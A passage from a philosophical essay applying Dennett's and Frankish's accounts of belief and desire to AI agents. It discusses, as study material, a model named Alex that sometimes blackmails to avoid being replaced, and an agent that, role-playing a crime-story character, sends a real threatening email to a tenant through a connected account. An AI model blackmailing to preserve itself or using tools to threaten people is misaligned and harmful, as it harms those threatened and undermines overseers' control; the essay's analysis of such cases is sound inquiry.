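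Dennett's approach is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish can't find any needs of a language model that informing or warning us would meet. He concludes that a model has a great many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, whose aim is to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Instructions can change the rules, so that in a story the replies no longer have to be true. A model playing this game doesn't advise, warn or apologise, and presumably doesn't threaten either.

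Frankish considers the objection that if one desire is enough to explain everything a chatbot writes, then people might only be playing the chat game too. He replies that people also do many things besides talking, and that explaining all of it takes more desires. This is a good reply, but it makes his conclusion depend on the chatbot doing nothing but chat. He notes that the game has no nonverbal moves, such as fetching things, but an agent that searches contacts, sends email and deletes files makes many such moves.

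The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of needs either. Frankish grants a chess program the desire to play chess, though it needs nothing, because it behaves as if it had that desire. By the same reasoning, an agent that developers have trained to complete tasks, and that behaves accordingly, has a desire to complete them. Someone could call completing tasks a larger game, but then its rules would have to include all the aims we were trying to avoid.

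Aims vary in how well they predict what models do. The paperclip goal predicts very little, only a few lines of private reasoning and nothing about the answer. "Alex wants to avoid being replaced" is somewhat better, but predicting blackmail from it alone would have been wrong in 78% of the unsteered runs. In many of those runs, the model considered blackmail and decided it would be inappropriate, so a good prediction has to include some scruples as well as the aim. In the potion game, "wants to brew a potion successfully" predicts GPT-5's choices better than "wants to learn the recipes".

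Dennett keeps his standard from being too easy to meet by requiring us to ascribe only the beliefs and desires that our predictions need. A thermostat can be said to want a certain temperature, but we shouldn't give it beliefs about rooms, because it can't tell a room from anything else it might be attached to.

We can apply the same rule to the email. If the agent wants to continue the story as Victor would, with whatever tools it has, we should expect the threat, another one on Friday, and no more once the story changes. If it wants to frighten this tenant, we should expect it to keep trying after the story is over, perhaps in a conversation about something else. Unless it does, we have no reason to ascribe the more personal aim to it. A developer could run this test with a fake tenant and a fake inbox, and the result would be useful whichever theory of intention is right.

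The answer matters less for deciding who is responsible. Leighton distinguishes between responding to rules, which a model can do by correcting itself when challenged, and being accountable for one's commitments, which it can't. Frankish thinks that if a system has no interests, we have nothing to appeal to when we want it to restrain itself, so we will probably have to control the people who build and use it. In the tenant's case, that means the user who connected a real account to a crime story and the company whose agent could send the email without asking first.
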